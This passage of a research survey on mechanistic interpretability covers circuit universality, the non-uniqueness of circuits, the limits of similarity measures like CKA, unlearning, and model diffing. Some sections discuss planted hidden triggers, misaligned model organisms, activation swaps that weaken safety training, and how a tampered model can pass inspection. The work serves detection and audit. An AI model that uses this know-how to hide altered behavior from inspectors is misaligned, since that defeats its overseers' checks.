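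In these networks, neurons of one frequency respond to a set of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining frequencies identifies the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers they counted in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs fit that curve. They compare the networks to versions of a standard search algorithm built with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits may differ in implementation.

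Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur in practice. They trained 703 networks of each type and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. Just before the first ReLU layer, networks with standard attention had the same flat disc of midpoints as those with constant attention. Two of the original models, which they downloaded, also had this disc.

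They found a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of a disc in MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side. But adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc, so they regard all these networks as doing the same calculation in different ways.

This is good evidence against a sharp division into clocks and pizzas, but their own results still show a difference. Although neither of the original measures separates the two types of transformer every time, their typical values of gradient symmetricity remain far apart. They also found that standard attention works as a weak form of multiplication in some neurons. The remaining difference is therefore one of degree, in how much multiplying the attention does and how strongly the logits depend on a − b. This difference matters little for whether the networks share an algorithm, but it helps predict which sums a damaged network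 will get wrong.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose outputs match a circuit's within some error. A circuit always has more than one interpretation, because changing the level of abstraction produces a different one.

Networks can use the same algorithm but spread it over very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Rescaling the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron raised this to 254. Both versions used the same circle-based method, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6% respectively.

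When the ordinary network first answered every training question correctly, nearly all its neurons contributed equally. The computation became concentrated in fewer neurons only later, as the network learned to answer new questions. Its internals therefore changed a lot while its answers on the training set stayed perfect.

The two versions also responded differently to further training. The concentrated network learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data and the distributed one in 1,540, while a new network needed 1,410. Sager and colleagues traced about two thirds of the concentrated network's advantage to neurons that training on addition had left nearly unused. Two models can therefore behave alike and use the same algorithm but respond differently to fine-tuning.

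### A family of solutions

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives a third operation in the set, and each operation can be undone. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two operations from a group, using seven groups in all, and proposed a method that covers all of them:

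1. Turn each of the two operations into a square matrix.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined operation.
3. For each candidate answer, multiply the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest for the correct answer.

Mathematicians call a suitable assignment of matrices a representation, but "matrix code" avoids confusion with a network's internal representations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and each frequency gives one code, so the circle method is a special case.

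In one S5 network, two codes explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product for the larger code from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.8 that random guessing would give.

All the networks Chughtai and colleagues examined fit this scheme, but the codes varied. Across 50 random starts on S5, most networks learned two codes, usually the one-dimensional code and a particular four-dimensional code. Others learned more codes or different ones, and none learned the six-dimensional code. The researchers concluded that weak universality holds on these tasks but strong universality does not.

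Later work complicates both halves of that conclusion. Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed and that explains both sets of observations. Their findings also make the choice of codes look less arbitrary. S5 has two four-dimensional codes, and networks learn one of them much more often. According to the paper, the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the more common code and 100 for the other.

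They also set a stricter test, asking whether an explanation helps to prove that a network is accurate. Their program builds an idealized network from the explanation, calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others in that network, and bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than the bound, the real network must also be right.

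Using their explanation, Wu and colleagues proved that 45 of 100 networks trained on S5 were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Using Stander and colleagues' explanation, they could prove nothing about any network's accuracy. They inspected the networks for which their own method failed and found that many did depart from their explanation. So one detailed explanation covered only about half of the networks, even though all of them solved the task and differed only in their random start.

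Ablation had not exposed these gaps. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the proposed algorithm, the results still supported that algorithm.

### When one part makes up for another

Ablation can also mislead because networks contain redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer causes a later one to compensate, so the internals change in two places but the output changes less than expected. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that favors the development of backups by switching off random units during training.

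The usual interpretation is that the later layer reacts to the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues instead that the later layer was already offsetting part of the removed component's effect. Suppose an attention head adds 10 to the correct token's logit and a later component always subtracts 60% of whatever the head adds, leaving a net contribution of 4. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 4, so the later component seems to have made up the other 6, but it is following the same rule as before. *The Hydra Effect* also found late MLP layers that push down the most likely token, which fits this account. Under either account, a small change in output doesn't show that the removed part had a small role.

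Redundancy varies a lot between networks. Sager and colleagues repeatedly deleted the neuron whose removal lowered accuracy most. Accuracy on new sums fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the concentrated network and after 61 in the distributed one.

If two neurons in a language model back each other up, removing both hurts performance more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Removing all 12 reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, and the effect of removing each subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

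These 12 neurons therefore don't seem to back each other up. But Yavuz chose them largely for their strong individual effects, which tends to exclude neurons with a backup. The experiment also doesn't rule out compensation elsewhere in the model.

### Do circuits recur in language models?

Evidence from separately trained language models is still limited. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small models that differ only in their random seed. The large-scale organization of their internals is very similar, with some differences that the study does not explain.

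Yavuz compared models from three families on questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while each model answered only the first step ("France"), then copied them into the model's run on the full question. The answer then began with the intermediate step in 9 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying 12 random neurons never changed which answer the model preferred.

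This suggests that the three families handle the intermediate step in broadly similar ways, though with different numbers of neurons. For a question about *The Lion King*, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Part of the effect comes from disruption alone, because copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also sharply reduced the correct answer's lead.

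Other studies search the same trained model for circuits many times. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 searches, under varying settings, for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for a greater-than task. All the circuits came from the same 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, but they often included different connections from that set. Only 94 connections appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80%.

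*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a task's circuit as the components found in at least a chosen share of the circuits for individual inputs, so the circuit's size depends on that threshold.

Two searches of the same network can agree more closely on an overall direction in its activations than on individual connections. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B for circuits twice, using different samples of examples. Of the connections found in either search, 77% appeared in both for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy. The method derives a direction from each circuit and adds it to the activations to change behavior. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.97 for sycophancy, and their effects on behavior were nearly the same.

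Some circuits are more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models distinguish living from nonliving things. Repeated searches with different seeds and examples found circuits that shared at least 80% of their connections. In GPT-2, removing the top 20 connections cut accuracy to 2%, while removing the most damaging alternative set of 20 left it at 87%. But the alternatives came only from connections ranked 21 to 200, so the test doesn't rule out another circuit that uses some of the top 20.

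Repeating a circuit search on one model measures how stable the search method is. It doesn't show whether a new training run would produce the same circuit, but it does provide a baseline for comparing models. If the circuits from two searches of the same model share only 58% of their connections, a similar overlap between circuits from two different models is not evidence that those models compute differently.

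### Several explanations for one behavior

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) eliminated imperfect search methods as a possible cause of the disagreement between searches by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

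Researchers first listed all the parts of a network that compute XOR on their own, then looked for logic gates that match what the units in each part do. Many parts reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations as logic gates.

Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from candidate algorithms. For example, one can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These algorithms have different intermediate values, so they looked for places in the network that hold those values. To test each place, they replaced its activations with those from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several places in the same network.

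This result is stronger than the dispute over clocks and pizzas because Méloux and colleagues kept the type of explanation fixed, so the competing explanations can't all be correct descriptions at different levels of detail.

The same problem can arise in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under an assumption of approximate linearity, that circuits with little overlap can explain the same behavior equally well. This is because different sets of connections can add up to the same effect. If four connections contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the correct answer's lead, the first and last together contribute 5, and so do the middle two. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the size of the model, so some will inevitably have nearly equal totals.

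Yavuz's two-step questions provide an example from real models. Copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer to some of these questions. For 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma, copying either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change it. This happened mostly when the model's confidence in its original answer was low. Such answers are easier to change, so the subsets are not necessarily two complete circuits.

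### What would single one out

The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behavior may not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit that uses only A reproduces the behavior, and so does an equally small circuit that uses only B.

Interventions on single units show which circuit matches the full network. When we set the input to 0 and force A to 1, the full network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B outputs 0, which rules that circuit out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit containing both remains.

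The choice of intervention also affects the result. In the capital-city experiment, Yavuz removed the 12 neurons by setting them to zero. Giving them their values from other capital-city questions instead hardly changed the correct answer's lead. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city. Comparing them with random neurons would not have revealed this, because removing random neurons had almost no effect.

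*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their conclusions. For experiments that copy activations, these include the assumptions that the chosen components account for every causal path and that the copying doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. The assumptions may still be false, but stating them lets other researchers know what to test.

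*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) adds that researchers can create apparent stability through their choice of analysis settings. It cites work by Miller and others in which seemingly minor choices about ablation greatly changed the scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behavior.

Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation and accepting any that predicts behavior or lets people control it. That seems reasonable for steering a model, since *CircuitSteer* got nearly the same effect from circuits that only partly overlapped. It is not enough for disabling a dangerous behavior by removing its circuit, because the model may have another circuit that produces it.

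## Why can nearly identical representations produce different behavior?

A model's activations can closely match those of a trusted model while its behavior differs. This can happen because later layers use the same activations differently, because the feature that decides the output accounts for little of the variation in the activations, or because the models differ only on inputs that nobody compared. A toy model is enough to show each of these. Take eight prompts, one for each combination of three properties:

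- a is +1 for English prompts and −1 for French ones.
- b is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones.
- c is +1 for long prompts and −1 for short ones.

Model 1 has two hidden units, with activations (a, 0.3b). Its output is the sign of the second activation, and the model refuses when that sign is positive. It therefore refuses harmful prompts and answers the rest.

### The same activations, used differently

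Suppose someone changes the last layer of a copy of Model 1 so that it outputs the sign of the first activation. The copy refuses every English prompt and answers every French one. Its hidden activations are identical to Model 1's, so every similarity measure gives the pair a perfect score, but the two models agree on only half of the prompts.

Linear predictivity, which measures how well one network's activations predict another's, can mislead in a similar way. Braun and colleagues tested it on linear networks and found that pairs computing the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs computing different functions. The type of solution affected the scores more. Networks whose hidden layers also carried information irrelevant to the task predicted other networks' activations well, whatever those networks computed.

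An inspector can catch a rewired last layer by comparing outputs, or by comparing activations at every layer instead of just one in the middle. Comparing activations helps less when they differ only slightly.

### A small feature that decides the output

Model 2 has activations (a, 0.3c) and also outputs the sign of the second one, so it refuses long prompts, whether or not they are harmful. These are the two models' activations and outputs for the four English prompts:

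| Prompt | Model 1 activations | Model 2 activations | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, short | (1, 0.3) | (1, −0.3) | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, long | (1, −0.3) | (1, 0.3) | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless, short | (1, −0.3) | (1, −0.3) | Answers | Answers |

The French prompts give the same pattern, so the models agree on half of the eight.

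To calculate linear CKA, multiply each of Model 1's units by each of Model 2's, prompt by prompt, and add up the products. The first units are identical, so their products add up to 8. Every other pair is uncorrelated and gives zero, which makes the top of the CKA formula 8² = 64. Within each model, the first unit's squared activations add up to 8 and the second unit's to 8 × 0.09 = 0.72, which makes the bottom 8² + 0.72² = 64.52. The score is

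CKA = 64/64.52 = 1/(1 + 0.3⁴) = 0.992.

The size of the second activation enters as a fourth power, so CKA rises toward 1 very quickly as that activation shrinks:

| Size of second activation | Its share of the variance | CKA | Prompts on which the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.941 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.992 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.9999 | 50% |

A small activation can have a large effect, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight. CCA ignores the size of each direction, so it would give these two models an average correlation of only 0.5 in every row. However, CCA is sensitive to noise, which makes it less reliable on real layers.

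### Inputs nobody compared

Suppose the inspector's harmful test prompts are all long and the harmless ones are all short. Models 1 and 2 then have identical activations and outputs on every test prompt, but they give opposite outputs on all of the other four prompts.

CKA is also exactly 1 on those four prompts, because Model 2's second activation is always the negative of Model 1's there and CKA ignores reflections. The score drops below 1 only when the inspector combines the two groups, and even then it is 0.992.

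Real training data leave gaps of this kind. Braun and colleagues show that the data don't constrain how a linear network's first layer responds to directions in which the inputs never vary. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, its weights can take any value without changing any activation on those images. When the researchers altered such weights in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, the test error didn't rise, but the networks became more sensitive to input noise. Someone who plants a hidden trigger, such as the year 2024 in the insecure-code experiment, deliberately exploits the same gap.

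### Why equally important features take up unequal shares

The factor of 0.3 in the toy models was arbitrary, but trained networks develop this kind of imbalance on their own. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was one of the values, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other values was odd. Each feature determined a separate output, so the two had equal roles once computed, and the networks learned to output both perfectly on new inputs.

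The researchers then used linear regression to predict each unit's activation from a feature's value, and calculated how much of the layer's total variance the predictions explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

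Both features controlled the network's outputs. Adding or subtracting the direction for one feature could reverse the output for that feature on every test input, and only extremely large changes affected the output for the other. Reversing the output for the hard feature took a much smaller change than for the easy one, as expected if the network encodes the hard feature with smaller activations.

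Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn the easy feature first. Its share keeps growing long after they have mastered it, especially while they are learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways. Different methods of computing exclusive-or, for instance, produce different intermediate values. Activity that helps compute the hard feature may therefore not correlate with the feature's final value, and the regression misses that activity. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared when the researchers counted variance explained by any pattern of the four relevant inputs. So the 5% figure understates how much of the layer helps compute the hard feature, but this is hard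 to correct without already knowing which inputs matter.

Besides difficulty, a feature's frequency and its place in the output affect how much variance it takes up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, and in transformers, features reported earlier in the output took up more. Sometimes the harder feature takes up more variance. In one experiment with ResNets, a common type of image network, an object's shape took up more variance than its color, although the networks learned color more easily. When each image contained three objects and the categories were simpler, color took up more. A feature's share of the variance therefore doesn't reliably indicate how important, or even how difficult, the feature is.

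### What variance-based analysis misses

Many methods treat variance as a stand-in for importance. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, and researchers often keep only the first few. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components of one network's last hidden layer, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature didn't rise above chance until they kept at least four. Removing the top components had the opposite effect. In a plot of the first two components, the inputs form two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the network computes only that feature.

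They suggest that this may explain an earlier result by Friedman and others, who reduced a transformer's queries and keys to their top principal components. The simplified model still worked on familiar inputs but failed on more challenging ones. If the model needs its subtler features mainly for difficult inputs, a simplification can remove them and still pass ordinary tests.

Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. A network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar under RSA to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same two hard features sometimes even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easy features. Cosine distance, which is less directly tied to variance, gave similar results.

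Sparse autoencoders may also miss features with little variance, because they are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, and leaving out such a feature adds little to that error.

Giving every direction equal weight would bring back CCA's problem with noise. In the network with two yes-or-no outputs, for example, at most two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the answers. Intervening on activations gives stronger evidence. But researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose what to intervene on, so they may confirm that one feature matters and never test another. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying a system's behavior as completely as possible and then looking for representations that explain all of it. This works well in networks with two outputs but is much harder in a language model.

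Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case. Every intermediate value looks meaningless to anyone without the key, but the calculation is systematic. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use more readable formats. But the example shows that unreadable activations don't prove that a computation is absent.

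### Fine-tuning as a natural experiment

Fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior a lot with only small changes to its weights. This gives researchers many pairs of models with similar internals and different behavior, and they can check what happened to the abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count a letter they had rarely or never counted before. In some of the fine-tuning data, the letter b always occurred one more time than the letter a. A model that can already count a's can answer correctly on these strings by counting the a's and adding one.

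The models seem to have done something like this. After fine-tuning with small steps, they no longer gave the number of a's, but a linear probe could still read it from their activations. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an old capability a "wrapper".

They also trained models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned the models not to write twists. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%. Further training to write twists raised it to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A control model that had never seen a twist in its original training also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% after the same numbers of steps. Without this control, the fast relearning could mean only that twists are easy to learn.

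In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in GPT-2 medium. They made the model less toxic using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while the cosine similarity between the old and new weights stayed above 0.99 in every part of the model.

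Some of GPT-2's MLP neurons, when active, make insults and swear words more likely. These neurons were still there after training, but small changes spread across earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated them less. When the researchers made just seven of the neurons more sensitive, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before training.

That explanation was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested it on several models by lowering the toxic neurons' activations to their post-training levels and leaving the rest of the original model unchanged. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the change must involve other neurons. The finding that the toxic neurons survive training still stands, but someone who examined only those neurons would miss most of what training did.

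More recent work finds similar effects in newer models. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters separately on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests, and compared activations before and after at three layers. These are the figures for the latest of the three, at the end of training:

| Task | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of sparse autoencoder features |
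|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Two activation vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either one. That difference is large enough for a small feature to change completely.

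The low feature similarities also call for some caution, because a sparse autoencoder switches a feature on only when its input crosses a threshold, so a slight movement can turn features on or off. Chopra also used autoencoders trained on the original model, and these may describe the fine-tuned model less well. The figures show that many small changes can occur despite a high cosine similarity, but some of those changes may not affect behavior.

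Sharma and Trivedi's activation swaps, which could weaken safety training, are also consistent with this explanation, though the researchers caution that a successful swap doesn't prove that fine-tuning made its changes in the earlier layers.

Training can also hide safe behavior. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) examines models that became less safe after training in reasoning. Certain prompts partly restored their refusals, and removing components tied to reasoning fully restored safe behavior. The paper concludes that the new abilities had masked the old safety mechanisms without deleting them, and reports similar results for models trained in other specialized fields.

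Training can also change a model more deeply. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, larger training steps could alter the original computation instead of only adding to it. The stage of training also matters. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that safety training after pretraining often makes only modest changes to the weights, and that models with safety built into their pretraining keep it better during later fine-tuning. If a model never learned something, retraining has no old ability to uncover. Barez and colleagues describe language models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of the pretraining data. These models still resisted acquiring the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on such material.

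### Unlearning that wears off

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous information. Developers usually check it by asking the model questions about that knowledge. If fine-tuning tends to hide abilities, a model could be unable to answer them and still hold the knowledge.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* by briefly retraining models after unlearning. In one experiment, they made a six-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method lowered its accuracy on these texts from 78.9% to 66.2%, and retraining on them once raised it to about 77%. For single unlearning requests like this one, CKA between the original and unlearned models stayed close to 1 at every layer.

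Retraining on the forgotten texts can overstate how much knowledge survived, because the model can relearn it from those texts. Retraining on other material restored accuracy more slowly. The high CKA is consistent with the knowledge being hidden in the model, but the worked example shows why a high CKA can't prove that nothing important changed.

Xu and colleagues then made 100 unlearning requests in a row, which did far more damage. They looked for an internal measure that could tell, before any retraining, whether the loss would last. The most useful was the mean PCA distance. For each layer, it takes the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, measures how far the average activation has moved in that plane, and averages the result over layers. Results for gradient ascent, a method that trains the model to predict the unwanted texts badly, were as follows:

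| Size of training steps (learning rate) | Accuracy after unlearning | PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three cases, but the PCA distance was more than ten times larger in the one that didn't recover. CKA also stayed low in that case but returned to nearly 1 in the others. Accuracy alone can be a very poor guide to whether a model will recover. With another method, which trains on random labels, accuracy fell to 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.0% in the same three settings, and retraining raised it to 80.5%, 80.8% and 4.3%.

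So internal measures did separate reversible from lasting forgetting here, but the lasting forgetting came from general damage to the model rather than targeted removal. In the last row of the table, the model also lost nearly all its accuracy on texts it was supposed to remember, and retraining didn't restore that either. The PCA distance tracks only the two directions of greatest variation in each layer, so it is well suited to detecting a badly damaged model but much less suited to confirming that one particular piece of knowledge is gone.

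Xu and colleagues found one possible case of lasting, targeted forgetting, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the other texts fell less, but still substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The "seemingly" matters because this retraining never used the forgotten texts, and in their main experiments as little as 10% of those texts was enough to restore performance.

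How well the PCA distance predicts recovery also depends on the retraining data. In a second run with the same method, the distance was 11.8, and retraining on texts the model was meant to keep raised accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. The gradient-ascent run with a distance of 11.5 recovered completely, but it was retrained on the forgotten texts. A threshold that predicts recovery after one kind of retraining may therefore fail for another, and a developer who releases a model's weights can't control which kind other people will try.

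## Can comparing a model before and after fine-tuning reveal how its behavior changed?

Measures such as CKA and PCA distance reduce a fine-tuned model's internal change to a single number. Model diffing tries to describe the change, for example as "this model now recommends risky investments". Researchers mostly test diffing methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, so they can check the description against that flaw. The methods often do well on these tests, though partly because of how researchers make the test models.

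### Subtracting activations

The simplest method runs both models on the same text and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, and average over the samples.
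3. Insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and see which tokens come out.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning. The tokens from step 3 included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about cat coffee.

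The full set had 33 model organisms, each with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

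| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Found the broad purpose (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

### Are the traces an artifact?

These traces may be so readable because the training data are so uniform. If every document is about baking, fine-tuning can reduce the training loss by biasing the model toward baking in every context, even at the start of an unrelated web page.

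To test this, the researchers took three small models trained on false facts and reset their activations along the difference direction to the original model's values. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the constant shift was a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that resetting its activations along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

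They also mixed ordinary text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. As few as 4,000 ordinary samples weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. With mixing, the models also learned the false facts less well, with a large drop in a small Llama model and smaller drops in the other two. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

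The 91% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how well the method would work on a commercial model, whose training covers many topics. The method could still help catch someone who fine-tunes a model on one narrow dataset, unless that person adds ordinary text to the dataset.

### Tracking features across training stages

The average difference between the two models' activations blends all the changes, but a sparse autoencoder can separate them into features. The easiest approach is to train the autoencoder on the original model, run it on both models' activations, and look for features that are more active after fine-tuning. Researchers have found "persona" features in misaligned models this way. But an autoencoder trained only on the original model may have no feature for a concept first learned in fine-tuning.

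Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and others introduced in 2024, updates the autoencoder instead. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher starts with an autoencoder trained on the original model and continues training it in three steps:

1. On the original model's activations for the fine-tuning data.
2. On the fine-tuned model's activations for the original data.
3. On the fine-tuned model's activations for the fine-tuning data.

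A feature that appears in the first step can't result from fine-tuning, because the model hasn't changed yet. Only features that first appear in the last step are likely to be new.

### How a crosscoder can mislabel a shared feature

A crosscoder's shared dictionary gives each feature one activation for a given text and two directions, one for each model. To reconstruct a model's activations, the crosscoder multiplies each feature's activation by the feature's direction for that model and adds the results. Researchers label a feature "chat-only" if its direction has zero length in the base model but not in the chat model.

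*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this label can be wrong for two reasons. Both come from the L1 penalty usually used to keep the number of active features small, which penalizes each feature by its activation times the combined length of its two directions.

The first error is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its activation is 1, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. Representing the base model's 0.3 exactly would add 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared reconstruction error. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and the feature looks as if it exists only in the chat model.

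The second error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. A "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature that are active on exactly the same texts also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched perfectly.

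To test whether a direction is really chat-only, researchers find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model. They divide the base multiple by the chat multiple. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near 1 means that the feature is equally present in both models. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder labeled 3,176 features chat-only, and most failed a version of this test.

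One fix is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, averaged over a batch of texts. It has no penalty on length, which removes the pressure to shrink weak directions. It also discourages duplicates, since two matching features take up two places when one would do. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One responds when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. But the crosscoder doesn't show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when the model uses it.

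### Delta-Crosscoder

Like sparse autoencoders, crosscoders can miss small changes, and narrow fine-tuning often makes only small ones. If an activation is 10 in the original model and 10.3 in the fine-tuned one, a crosscoder that reconstructs both as 10 misses only 0.04% of their combined squared size but all of the difference between them.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the loss that applies to the difference itself:

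‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Here a and b are the original and fine-tuned models' activations, W_base and W_ft contain the features' directions in each model, and z contains the features' activations. In the dictionary, 20% of the features are reserved as shared and are set to zero in this term, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. The term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

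To make the differences larger, they also have the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then run both models on all the answers. The crosscoder normally trains on some of the fine-tuning data too, but leaving that data out made little difference in the two settings where they tried it.

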